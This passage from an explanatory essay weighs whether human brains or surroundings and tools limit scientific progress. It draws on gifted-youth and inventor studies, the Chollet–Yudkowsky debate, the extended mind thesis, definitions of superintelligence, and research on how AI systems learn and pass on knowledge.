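The law also measures only time, so it can't represent a step that a person cannot do at all, such as grasping how five variables interact. A mind that could do it would have an advantage that can't be expressed as a speedup. No one has measured what share of scientific work people do in their heads, so the one-fifth share in this example is an illustration, not an estimate.

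### The same tools in different hands

If the steps people must still do in their heads matter, people with the same tools should achieve different things. Some of the best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project. According to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50 year study teach us about giftedness* (2022), it has followed more than 5,000 people since 1971. They took the SAT, a university entrance test intended for people of about 17, before they turned 13, because a test for their own age would have been too easy to separate the able from the exceptionally able.

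*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 participants who had scored in the top 1 per cent for their age. More than 25 years later, the highest-scoring quarter were considerably more likely than the lowest-scoring quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, an academic or literary publication or a very high income. The lowest quarter also did much better than the general population. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the project, conclude that there is no threshold above which further ability stops mattering.

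Of 320 participants whose scores only one child in 10,000 reaches, 15 per cent held a patent, compared with about 1 per cent of the population, and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports that 4.1 per cent of 1,650 people from the top 1 per cent in mathematics had tenure at a major research university. Duke University selected another 259 children at the one-in-10,000 level. Fewer of them held patents (9 per cent), but 39 per cent had published research, compared with 24 per cent of the group of 320, so the size of the advantage depends partly on which accomplishment is counted.

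High scorers usually get a better education too, so these comparisons mix the effects of ability and education. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* deals with part of this problem by comparing people with the same level of degree, in a sample of 1,586 from the top 1 per cent. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), those with higher mathematics scores before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication as adults. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern remains after also controlling for the quality of the university.

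This is good evidence that similar tools and training do not make people equally productive, but weaker evidence that differences between their brains are the reason. Two people with doctorates may have had very different supervisors, laboratories and salaries, and a test score at 12 reflects years of schooling and encouragement. It may also reflect how much a child enjoys mathematics, which could matter as much in a scientific career as speed or working memory.

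Ability was also far from enough to guarantee a patent or a refereed publication. Of 563 highly able participants who took extra tests of spatial ability, only 160 had either by the age of 48. Among those 160, mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of work they had produced. Adding spatial scores raised this to 18 per cent, so the tests left most of the variation unexplained.

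### Who gets to use the tools

Who becomes an inventor depends partly on opportunity. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. To check whether ability explained this kind of gap, they used New York City school records. Mathematics scores at about age eight predicted very well who would later get a patent, but they accounted for less than a third of the gap in patenting between children from high- and low-income families. Even among children with the highest scores, those from poorer families were much less likely to invent.

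The figure of "less than a third" describes the gap between rich and poor children, not the differences between individuals, so it does not show that ability matters little. If two groups have similar scores, ability cannot explain why one group invents more, however strongly it affects what each child goes on to do.

To see whether surroundings caused the difference, Bell and his co-authors looked at what people invented. Children who grew up near many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, and in the same narrow field. Someone whose parents had patented amplifiers, for example, was much more likely to patent amplifiers than antennas. Girls followed the example of local women inventors but not of local men. Genes are unlikely to give people a talent for amplifiers but not antennas, so contact with inventors probably made the difference. The team estimates that moving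 a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17 to 50 per cent.

At the colleges that produce the most inventors, students from poor and rich families had similar equipment and went on to patent at fairly similar rates. But these colleges choose students partly by ability, so the students probably had similar ability too.

Data from Finland also suggest that opportunity affects who becomes an inventor. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) studied 1.45 million people, of whom 0.6 per cent had become inventors. Finland has low income inequality and free universities, yet people with the richest parents were still about ten times as likely to invent as those with the poorest. Much of this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the parents' education.

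The researchers found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased a child's chance of inventing. To separate the effect of education from inherited intelligence, they used the distance between a parent's birthplace and the nearest university when the parent was 19, since living closer made a degree more likely whatever the parent's talents. The result was similar for men whose IQ scores they could include from military service. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s, which suggests that schools can replace some of what educated parents provide.

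Individual ability still mattered in Finland. In an earlier paper, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), the same economists found that IQ predicted who would invent even among brothers close in age, who share most of their home surroundings. A high IQ also increased a man's chance of becoming an inventor by more if his father was richer. If so, talent and opportunity multiply each other's effects, and it makes little sense to ask which is the real source of invention.

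Bell and his co-authors calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. This supports Chollet's view that surroundings hold people back, because the increase would require no change to anyone's brain. But the team calls the people who missed their chance "lost Einsteins", and their loss matters only if their minds could have done something that other people's minds could not.

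### What exceptional people can and cannot show

Chollet used exceptional people to argue that brains are not what limits progress. In the passages of his 2017 essay that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If the brain decided how well people solve problems, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world.
2. They do not.
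3. So their surroundings, not their brains, set the limit.
4. A machine with a superhuman brain, placed in the same surroundings, would therefore achieve little more than a clever person.

Some exceptional people do achieve exceptional things. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who answered Chollet with just three names, von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. The most able participants in the American study did far better than average, and one person in the Duke group holds 43 patents. None of them has taken over the world, but that is a test of political power as much as intelligence. Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that the people who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them. Vinding makes a similar point in *When Machines Improve Machines* about von Neumann, a mathematical genius who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union without delay. Vinding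 doubts that someone with that attitude would have been good at gaining power.

Chollet's conclusion about surroundings treats the question as all or nothing. A person can need both a good brain and a good library, so better brains might still make a difference even though brains alone do not produce success.

Yudkowsky mainly attacks the last step, from people to machines. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that nobody is born with an entirely new mental ability. If an ability needed ten separate genes, and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour a combination that appears so rarely, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species. People therefore differ only within a narrow range, and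 we can't tell from it what a very different mind could do. He compares this to judging whether humans can build rockets by looking at the cleverest chimpanzee.

This shows that a limit on all minds can't be inferred from human geniuses, which is all Yudkowsky needs to answer Chollet. The chimpanzee example gives less support to the idea that a better brain would achieve far more. Humans built rockets with the help of thousands of years of accumulated culture, and Vinding thinks people give the brain too much of the credit. The narrow range of human ability also weakens the evidence on both sides. If geniuses are too much like other people to show where more ability stops helping, the American study can't show that it keeps helping far beyond their level.

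### Speeding up the researchers

Chollet made a more specific claim about his own field: "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." In the reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and still have computers, but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, and that making the computers a thousand times faster instead would probably speed it up by a factor of 5 at most.

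We can check these guesses with Amdahl's law. If thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole job only 50 times, about 2 per cent of the original time went on something other than thinking. If computers accounted for only that 2 per cent, making them a thousand times faster would speed up research by about 2 per cent, far less than a factor of 5. The guesses are still consistent, because Yudkowsky gives the 5 as an upper limit. He also expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and Amdahl's law does not cover such changes to the steps of the job.

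Chollet's claim implies a very different estimate of the share of time spent thinking. If thinking took up only a tenth of the time needed to design an AI system, researchers who thought a thousand times faster would finish only about 10 per cent sooner in the simplest case. A share that low could be right for a project in which researchers mostly wait for computers to train a model, but it is much less plausible for the years when they were working out which kinds of model to build. Neither man cites a measurement, so the thought experiment shows that faster thinking would help, but not by how much.

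Vinding offers a better defence of Chollet's position. He argues that even a million times as many software developers would soon have to wait for hardware and energy, and that speeding those up means advancing the whole economy. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel already used its latest chips to design the next ones, yet its growth had slowed as it got larger.

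Yudkowsky replies to a similar passage in Chollet's essay that clever agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. That is true of the economy over centuries, but getting around a shortage of power stations may itself involve building something slowly. Vinding's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a limit to what faster thinking can achieve, but it doesn't show that the limit is low. In the officer's investigation, waiting for bacteria to grow limited the total gain to about 5.3 times, but nearly half of that gain came from thinking faster.

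## Whether a person and their tools count as one thinking system

The estimates for the health officer's investigation separated the thinking in her head from the work her tools did. Some philosophers believe this draws the boundary of thinking in the wrong place. According to the extended mind thesis, objects outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind when they play the right role. Chollet's remark that "we are our tools" is close to this idea. If the thesis is true, a person may not be limited by what their brain can do, which could seem to end the dispute about headroom.

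### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed the thesis in *The Extended Mind*, which begins with three ways to check whether a shape on a screen fits a gap. A person can imagine turning the shape, or press a button that turns it on the screen, as Kirsh and Maglio's Tetris players did. In some future, a person might also use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to count as thinking just as much as imagining the turn. The button does the same job as the implant. The main difference is that the button is outside the head, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why that should matter.

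The parity principle in philosophy is the general rule that if something outside the head does a job people would readily call thinking inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

As the philosopher Brie Gertler points out, this covers only the processing of information. The more contentious half of the argument is about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. The argument about them has three premises and a conclusion:

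1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of how it guides a person's actions, wherever it is stored.
3. The address in the notebook guides Otto's actions in the same way.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of his belief was in the notebook.

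Premise 1 matches how people normally talk. A person thinking about lunch still has beliefs about where they live. Premise 2 is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. A critic can reject functionalism, but would need a reason other than the notebook's location, because whether location matters is the point in dispute.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Clark and Chalmers consider several differences between a notebook and a memory. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could damage Inga's brain. Otto has to look at a page, while Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in front of it, and we would still call them memories.

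They also imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, so the difference in behaviour comes from the notebooks. But a wrong street sign could also send him there, and few people would say that the sign was part of his mind. To rule out signs, Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it contains something relevant.
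- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

They consider the first three crucial. They are less sure about the fourth, because people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open their criticism in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of looking only at how a person interacts with a tool and ignoring what happens inside it. Philosophers call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, a pianist depends on a piano and constantly responds to it, but the piano is not part of the pianist.

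Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the thesis against this charge and the related charge that its supporters have no criterion for telling thinking apart from other processes. According to Piredda, the two critics accept that an extended mind is logically possible but deny that any exist. The critics' criterion is that thinking uses representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The ink in Otto's notebook does not meet this criterion, because it means "53rd Street" only to people who have learned to read. Clark has replied that people can reason with an imagined Venn diagram, whose circles have a meaning that somebody invented.

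In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams (a different Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the thesis commits the fallacy. They seem to be right about Otto, because the argument depends on what the notebook does for him, and a pencil does not store the mathematician's beliefs or guide her to places. The joke works better against anyone who thinks that close interaction is enough to make a tool part of a thinking system. Adams and Maher still think it raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a person and a tool. They answer that it does so only if the whole system takes responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

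### Tools that support a mind in the head

The philosopher Robert Rupert offered a simpler alternative in 2004. He argued that tools help a mind that stays inside the head, a view called embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that both sides agree people rely heavily on their surroundings, but only supporters of the extended mind say that some of those surroundings are literally parts of the mind.

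Rupert's main evidence was that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they only read it, and learning one list of word pairs can make it harder to learn a similar list. If psychologists treated notebooks and brains as the same kind of memory, they would have trouble finding any laws that applied to both. Popple (2026) accepts functionalism but makes a similar objection in *The Write Kind of Memory*. She argues that biological memory reconstructs the past and helps regulate what a person accepts as knowledge, while Otto's notebook does neither.

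Supporters reply that the notebook only has to do roughly the same job as human memory. An alien whose memory had none of our peculiarities could still remember where a museum was. According to *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024), later supporters dropped the requirement that tools resemble the brain at all. These supporters argue that a tool can become part of a person's thinking by adding something the brain does badly.

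Rupert and Clark would predict the same behaviour from Otto, including how long he takes to find a page. They disagree about which description is better for psychology, and Rupert's is probably more useful for studying memory in the laboratory.

### The internet and shared libraries

Critics also worry about where the mind would stop. If a notebook can contain beliefs, someone with a phone might already believe everything on Wikipedia. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many more people now fit that description. In 2008, Chalmers wrote that his new iPhone had already taken over some of his brain's central functions.

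The fourth condition, past acceptance, would keep most of Wikipedia out of a person's beliefs, because no one person has read most of it. Without this condition, someone who trusts what their phone tells them would count as believing millions of things they have never heard of. But the condition would also exclude ordinary beliefs that people pick up without noticing. The second condition, easy access, would exclude some of what is online in difficult subjects. Non-experts who took the GPQA science test had the web and still could not find most of the answers.

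Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, avoids this problem by treating Otto as an extreme case. In a 2010 paper he argued that tools support thinking to different degrees, depending on how much a person trusts them, how closely the person and the tool have adapted to each other, and whether other people use them too. He compared this with cooking, which does some of the work of digestion, though biologists gain little by calling pots part of the digestive system.

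Most tools that raised human ability are shared, including number systems, libraries and the chart on which Hutchins's navigation team plotted its position. Their users can't simply trust them the way Otto trusts his own handwriting, because other people may have made mistakes or lied. Sterelny's account therefore fits the history of culture better than the story of Otto does, and it doesn't require deciding whose mind a shared tool is part of.

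### Whether a chatbot qualifies

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI (2025)*, Clark argues that people by nature build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that remembering this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. This general point doesn't make any particular chatbot part of its user's mind, so the original conditions are still useful for judging each case.

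People who consult a chatbot about almost everything, and can easily reach it on their phones, may meet the first two conditions, although getting a good answer often depends on knowing what to ask. The third condition, automatic acceptance, is harder to meet because chatbots sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which careful users check for. Users who don't check come closest to meeting it, but they are also the easiest to mislead. No new answer can meet the fourth condition, because the user cannot have accepted it before the chatbot produced it.

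So for most people an ordinary chatbot doesn't meet the original conditions. A chatbot that retrieves notes its user wrote and approved comes much closer, but in that role it does the same job as Otto's notebook.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the conditions themselves are unsuitable, because they were made for tools that produce nothing of their own. They give the example of a smart tennis racket that anticipates the player's strokes and changes them, even though the player may feel completely in control. Normally, the less we notice a tool, the more its movements are our own, but this isn't true of the racket. They compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself in the potter's hands.

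They also describe a conference guest searching for a word to describe a philosopher's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the guest adopts it to express an opinion that was the guest's own. They call the equivalent process with AI "midtended" cognition, because it falls between carrying out one's own intention and extending it with a passive tool. They consider it closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook. Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that another person could hold part of someone's beliefs, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. A trusted chatbot might qualify on similar grounds, but the customer still could not name the meals without the waiter.

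### What the thesis settles about brain limits

Whether a person and their tools count as one thinking system settles very little about how far tools can take people beyond the limits of their brains. Clark and Chalmers accept that Inga probably has a much faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook, but they argue that this makes no difference to whether he has a belief. They imagine a third person, Lucy, whose biological memory has an equally poor connection to the rest of her brain. In their view, Lucy thinks less efficiently but still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

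That is a reasonable answer to a question about belief, but the dispute about headroom is partly about efficiency. Suppose Inga recalls a fact in one second and Otto needs 15 seconds to look it up. Gathering the facts for a decision that requires 40 of them then takes Inga 40 seconds and Otto ten minutes, even if the notebook is part of his mind and he believed all 40 facts from the start. Putting the facts on one page would save Otto most of that time, but he would still have to relate them a few at a time, as people did with Halford's bar graphs.

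The thesis supports Chollet against Chiang on whether better tools can make people more intelligent. But premise 4 of the argument against headroom is that people can already get most of what machines offer, and someone would have to measure that whether or not tools count as part of the mind.

Comparing a person's performance with and without a tool is useful even if the tool is part of the person. Clark and Chalmers liken taking away the notebook to removing part of the brain, but they also accept that the abilities people carry in their brains and bodies are worth studying in their own right.

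If tools can be part of a person's thinking system, they should count as part of an AI system's too. Clark has resisted putting machines at the centre of such systems, and *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that the brain remains the core. The paper proposes that a machine could instead be the core and use people as outside resources. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* suggests that such machines could benefit from people, as people do from notebooks, because each contributes something the other lacks.

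In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an OpenAI language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and called the result Digital Andy. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's internal settings do not change, so the system looks a lot like Otto with his notebook. Even so, they concluded that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended AI system.

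Researchers can test whether a database improves a person's answers without deciding whether the two count as one thinking system. But they have to report which system they tested. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, notes that people often discuss language models as if they worked alone, although many commercial ones can run programs or search the web.

### Choosing a fair comparison

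Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that comparisons of AI and human reasoning should let both use their characteristic tools. He writes that testing a tool-using AI model without tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

His paper also analyses the scores of 39 AI models on 14 tests and finds a single factor of general ability, like the one in human test scores. On five of the tests, this factor explained 92 per cent of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 per cent for those released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks the models were specialising, partly because tools had begun to take over routine procedures. The drop is weak evidence about tools, since each group had only seven models and the tests were meant to be taken without tools. His case for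 equipping both sides doesn't depend on this result.

Testing a person and an AI model with their usual tools is a good way to predict which will do better at a real job, but it makes the result harder to explain. If an AI model with a programming tool beats a person with a calculator, the programming tool may be the reason. Chiang's solution was to give both the same tool. Even with the same search engine, though, an AI model can read a thousand results in the time a person takes to read one. The comparison is still valid, because reading speed is one of the advantages in dispute.

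| Comparison | What it can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person and an AI system, both without tools | What each can do alone | Neither normally works this way |
| Both with the same tools | Which differences remain when equipment is equal | Most tools suit one side better |
| An AI system with its tools, and people with everything except AI | Whether AI offers something people could not already get | Someone has to choose which human tools to allow |
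| An AI system alone, and the same system with people helping | Whether people still add anything | Poor teamwork can hide what people could add |

To define superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had to choose what to compare AI systems with. *From AGI to ASI* points out that human performance rises as people's technology and education improve. If every tool counts, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. Better computers would also help both people and AI systems, though the team expects AI systems to gain more.

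Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts in their comparison to the technology and learning available in 2010, so that the standard doesn't rise as tools improve. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts working on a single problem for ten years in a well-coordinated group. It must be able to do so across virtually all areas of human activity, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 years of expert work in at most one year.

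People in 2010 had search engines, online encyclopaedias, email and fast computers, but no modern language models. The cut-off therefore fits Smith's reading of Chollet, which leaves AI out of people's tools. A pass would be strong evidence against premise 4, but a failure would be only weak evidence for it, because a machine could fall short of an entire research field and still be far ahead of any one person with tools.

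Nobody could run this test directly, since it would mean keeping thousands of experts away from newer technology for ten years. Researchers would have to estimate the human result from what whole fields have achieved. Genewein and colleagues also assume good coordination, which leaves out most of the time that real fields lose to duplicated work and poor communication. A pass wouldn't show whether the system won by running a million copies of an ordinary mind or by understanding something that no person could.

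Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. This definition needs no cut-off date, and people could use any technology they liked. They rejected it because it might be much harder to meet, especially if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought readers would misunderstand the name. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, someone would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

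The rejected definition may be more useful for the dispute about headroom, because researchers can try it on a small scale by giving the same problems to an AI system with and without human partners. The problems would have to be varied and difficult. If they were all long multiplication, a pocket calculator would pass, since mathematicians could not improve its answers. If people did improve the AI system's results on harder problems, researchers would still need to find out whether the people reasoned better or just had information the system had not been given.

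## How AI systems take up and pass on human culture

Most current AI systems learned from text that people wrote, so they use human help even when they work alone. If human ability comes mostly from culture, it matters whether AI systems lack culture, inherit it or can do without it.

### Levy's argument from culture

The philosopher Levy (2016) argued in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that machines relying on processing power alone would probably not outdo people intellectually. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861, Aboriginal people gave the explorers cakes made from nardoo seeds. The explorers turned down further help and made their own, grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water as they had seen others do, but they left out the roasting. The food satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

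Levy's reasoning runs:

1. People owe their success mainly to cumulative culture. They need intelligence too, but it is not enough.
2. A machine that was merely more intelligent would lack what explains human success.
3. So there is little reason to expect it to outdo people intellectually.

Levy admits that the conclusion does not strictly follow, since people can outcompete birds without learning to fly. A machine might, for example, succeed by reasoning quickly and without human biases. But he argues that some biases are useful in a group. Scientists tend to look for evidence for their own theories, but their rivals look just as hard for flaws, so together they test each theory well. Removing the bias might make the group worse at finding the truth.

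He saw no obstacle in principle to machines acquiring culture, and he expected them to read digitised books and journals. He thought this knowledge would go out of date as the world changed, so machines would also have to add to it. If they did, a "cultural ratchet" could carry them past people. He hoped they would still value people as a source of different opinions, but conceded they might simulate those opinions instead.

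Levy aimed his argument mainly at a machine without culture. Developers have since built language models, which start with a great deal of human culture, so his argument has little force against them. It does raise the question of whether they can add to that culture.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Training software gives it a passage of text and has it predict the next word or part of a word. The software then changes the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. Repeating this over a vast amount of text builds facts, styles and methods of reasoning into the numbers, because these all help with prediction.

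Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much.

Much of culture is never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that no team had succeeded using published articles alone, and that every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even the makers of Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, did not know what they needed to record. Scientists also publish successful experiments more often than failed ones, so an AI model's training text contains less about what doesn't work.

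### Libraries or learners

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are closer to libraries and markets than to intelligent agents. A market price reduces a complicated supply chain to one number that a buyer can use without understanding the chain. Similarly, a language model summarises an enormous body of text, losing some detail, and lets people reorganise it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers during training.

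Farrell and colleagues argue that people can investigate a changing world and revise their beliefs, while large models only pass on and rearrange what people have found. They accept that a future machine might investigate the world for itself, but deny that enlarging current designs will produce such a machine.

Gopnik had tested part of this idea with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They asked young children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. The children chose the teapot more often than the models did. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

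Training by trial and error is a bigger challenge to the comparison with libraries, because a library cannot improve with practice. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had first learned from text and then practised on problems with checkable answers. A program rewarded correct answers without showing the model how people reach them. During this practice, the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

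The practice may mostly have made the model more reliable at using methods it had already absorbed. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after this kind of training. Given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many as the trained ones. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the same year that longer training let a model solve some problems that the original model got wrong on every attempt.

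In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They are right that these systems draw heavily on human writing. But a system can inherit most of its knowledge and still learn from its own attempts, as scientists do.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Its designers gave it the rules and a network that started out playing at random. It then repeated the following steps:

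1. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations. The network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning.
2. The program played the game to the end against itself, and the rules determined the winner.
3. Training adjusted the network to suggest the moves that the search had preferred and to predict the winner more accurately.
4. The improved network guided the search in later games.

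After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play that many. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts, and it predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

In Go, a machine surpassed human players without learning from the strategies people had accumulated, though people still had to invent the game and design the learning method. Training only against itself can also leave a program with weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program trained in a similar way, by slowly encircling its stones. Most human players would have noticed this tactic. Another AI program had found the weakness by playing KataGo many times.

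*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, explains AlphaGo Zero's success by the practically unlimited data that self-play provides. The rules of Go describe everything that can happen in a game, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. They also give every game a clear result. Other fields meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Field | How a system can practise | What checks the result | What the check can miss |
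|---|---|---|---|
| Go | It plays against itself | The rules | Nothing that affects who wins |
| Formal mathematics | It writes proofs | A proof assistant | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Programming | It writes and runs code | Automatic tests | Untested faults, and whether the program is useful |
| Laboratory science | It uses imperfect simulations or real experiments | Measurements | Whether the experiment answers the question |

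Mathematics comes closest to Go. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which practised by writing proofs for a proof assistant to check, helped achieve a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it practised largely on formal versions of problems that people had written. Genewein and colleagues cite more recent results, including a formally checked proof that AI systems proposed for a conjecture about quantum computing, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Program translation suits automatic checking because one can run both programs and compare what they do.

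Cells still take time to grow in the laboratory, and a simulation of them is limited by what people know about them. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over five decades. Genewein and colleagues think that AI systems may overcome shortages of data by generating their own through simulation and interaction with the real world. This is plausible, but interaction with the real world can't produce five million experiments in three days.

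### Copying a trained model

A person teaches mostly through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second, and the student then needs years of practice. Copying an AI model's files produces a model that can immediately do everything the original can. The files of DeepSeek's R1 model contain 671 billion numbers of about 8 bits each. Sending them over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes about an hour and a half, while reciting them at the speed of speech would take about 4,400 years.

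Copies can also pool what they learn. Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking up objects. Over two months the arms made more than 800,000 attempts, and the team used all the attempts to train one network that could control any of the arms. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compares this pooling to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

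Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. In most chatbots these stay fixed between training runs, so whatever one copy works out in a conversation is lost unless someone saves the text or uses it in later training. Models with different designs can't simply combine their weights, so they have to learn from each other's outputs.

A drawback of exact copying is that it produces none of the lucky improvements that raise skill in Henrich's model of culture. AI models from different companies can also be surprisingly alike. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. If Levy is right that groups reason better when their members disagree, a million similar models may be poor at finding one another's mistakes.

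### Whether AI agents build on one another's work

AI agents can also pass on knowledge as people do, by demonstrating it or writing it down. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on simple tasks, such as finding a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. Each generation watched the best performer from the previous one and gradually had to act alone. After several generations, the networks did better than a single learner with the same total experience.

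In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six language models in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents played one life each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next agent. With all six models, the chain of eight agents learned more slowly than the single agent. The eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives.

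The notes were long enough to hold the rules. Each game's designer had stated them within 300 characters, and agents that received the designer's note averaged at least 4.6 out of 5. To find out where knowledge was lost, Liu changed what the agents could read. The table gives one model's average scores in the last four lives, on the ten games where its chains lost the most.

| How agents learned about earlier lives | Score out of 5 |
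|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, whose writer could read the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| One agent played and remembered every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through the events, so changing agents caused no loss. Most of the loss came from repeatedly summarising summaries. If a rule takes several agents' lifetimes to notice, an early writer doesn't know which observations will matter and leaves out important ones. Hipparchus could discover the slow drift of the stars because he had Timocharis's measurement, not just his conclusions.

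In 2021, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that chains of people leaving messages about video games learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. Liu's games changed their layout in every life, which may have made lessons about them harder to pass on, so the two experiments do not show that people do this better than AI systems.

Agents can avoid some of this loss by keeping a shared store of what they learn. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put groups of three agents in separate copies of the video game Minecraft. The agents shared written lessons every two game days and shared working programs without rewriting them. They reached advanced stages of the game, and their store also helped a new group running on a different model. But the main comparison was with agents that had no lasting memory, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from sharing.

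*EpiCon* (2026) tested whether knowledge could pass in both directions between AI systems. One system built a bank of experience from 1,000 questions, and a second system added to it from another 1,000. The first system then improved on eight or nine of eleven tests, depending on which system had started the bank.

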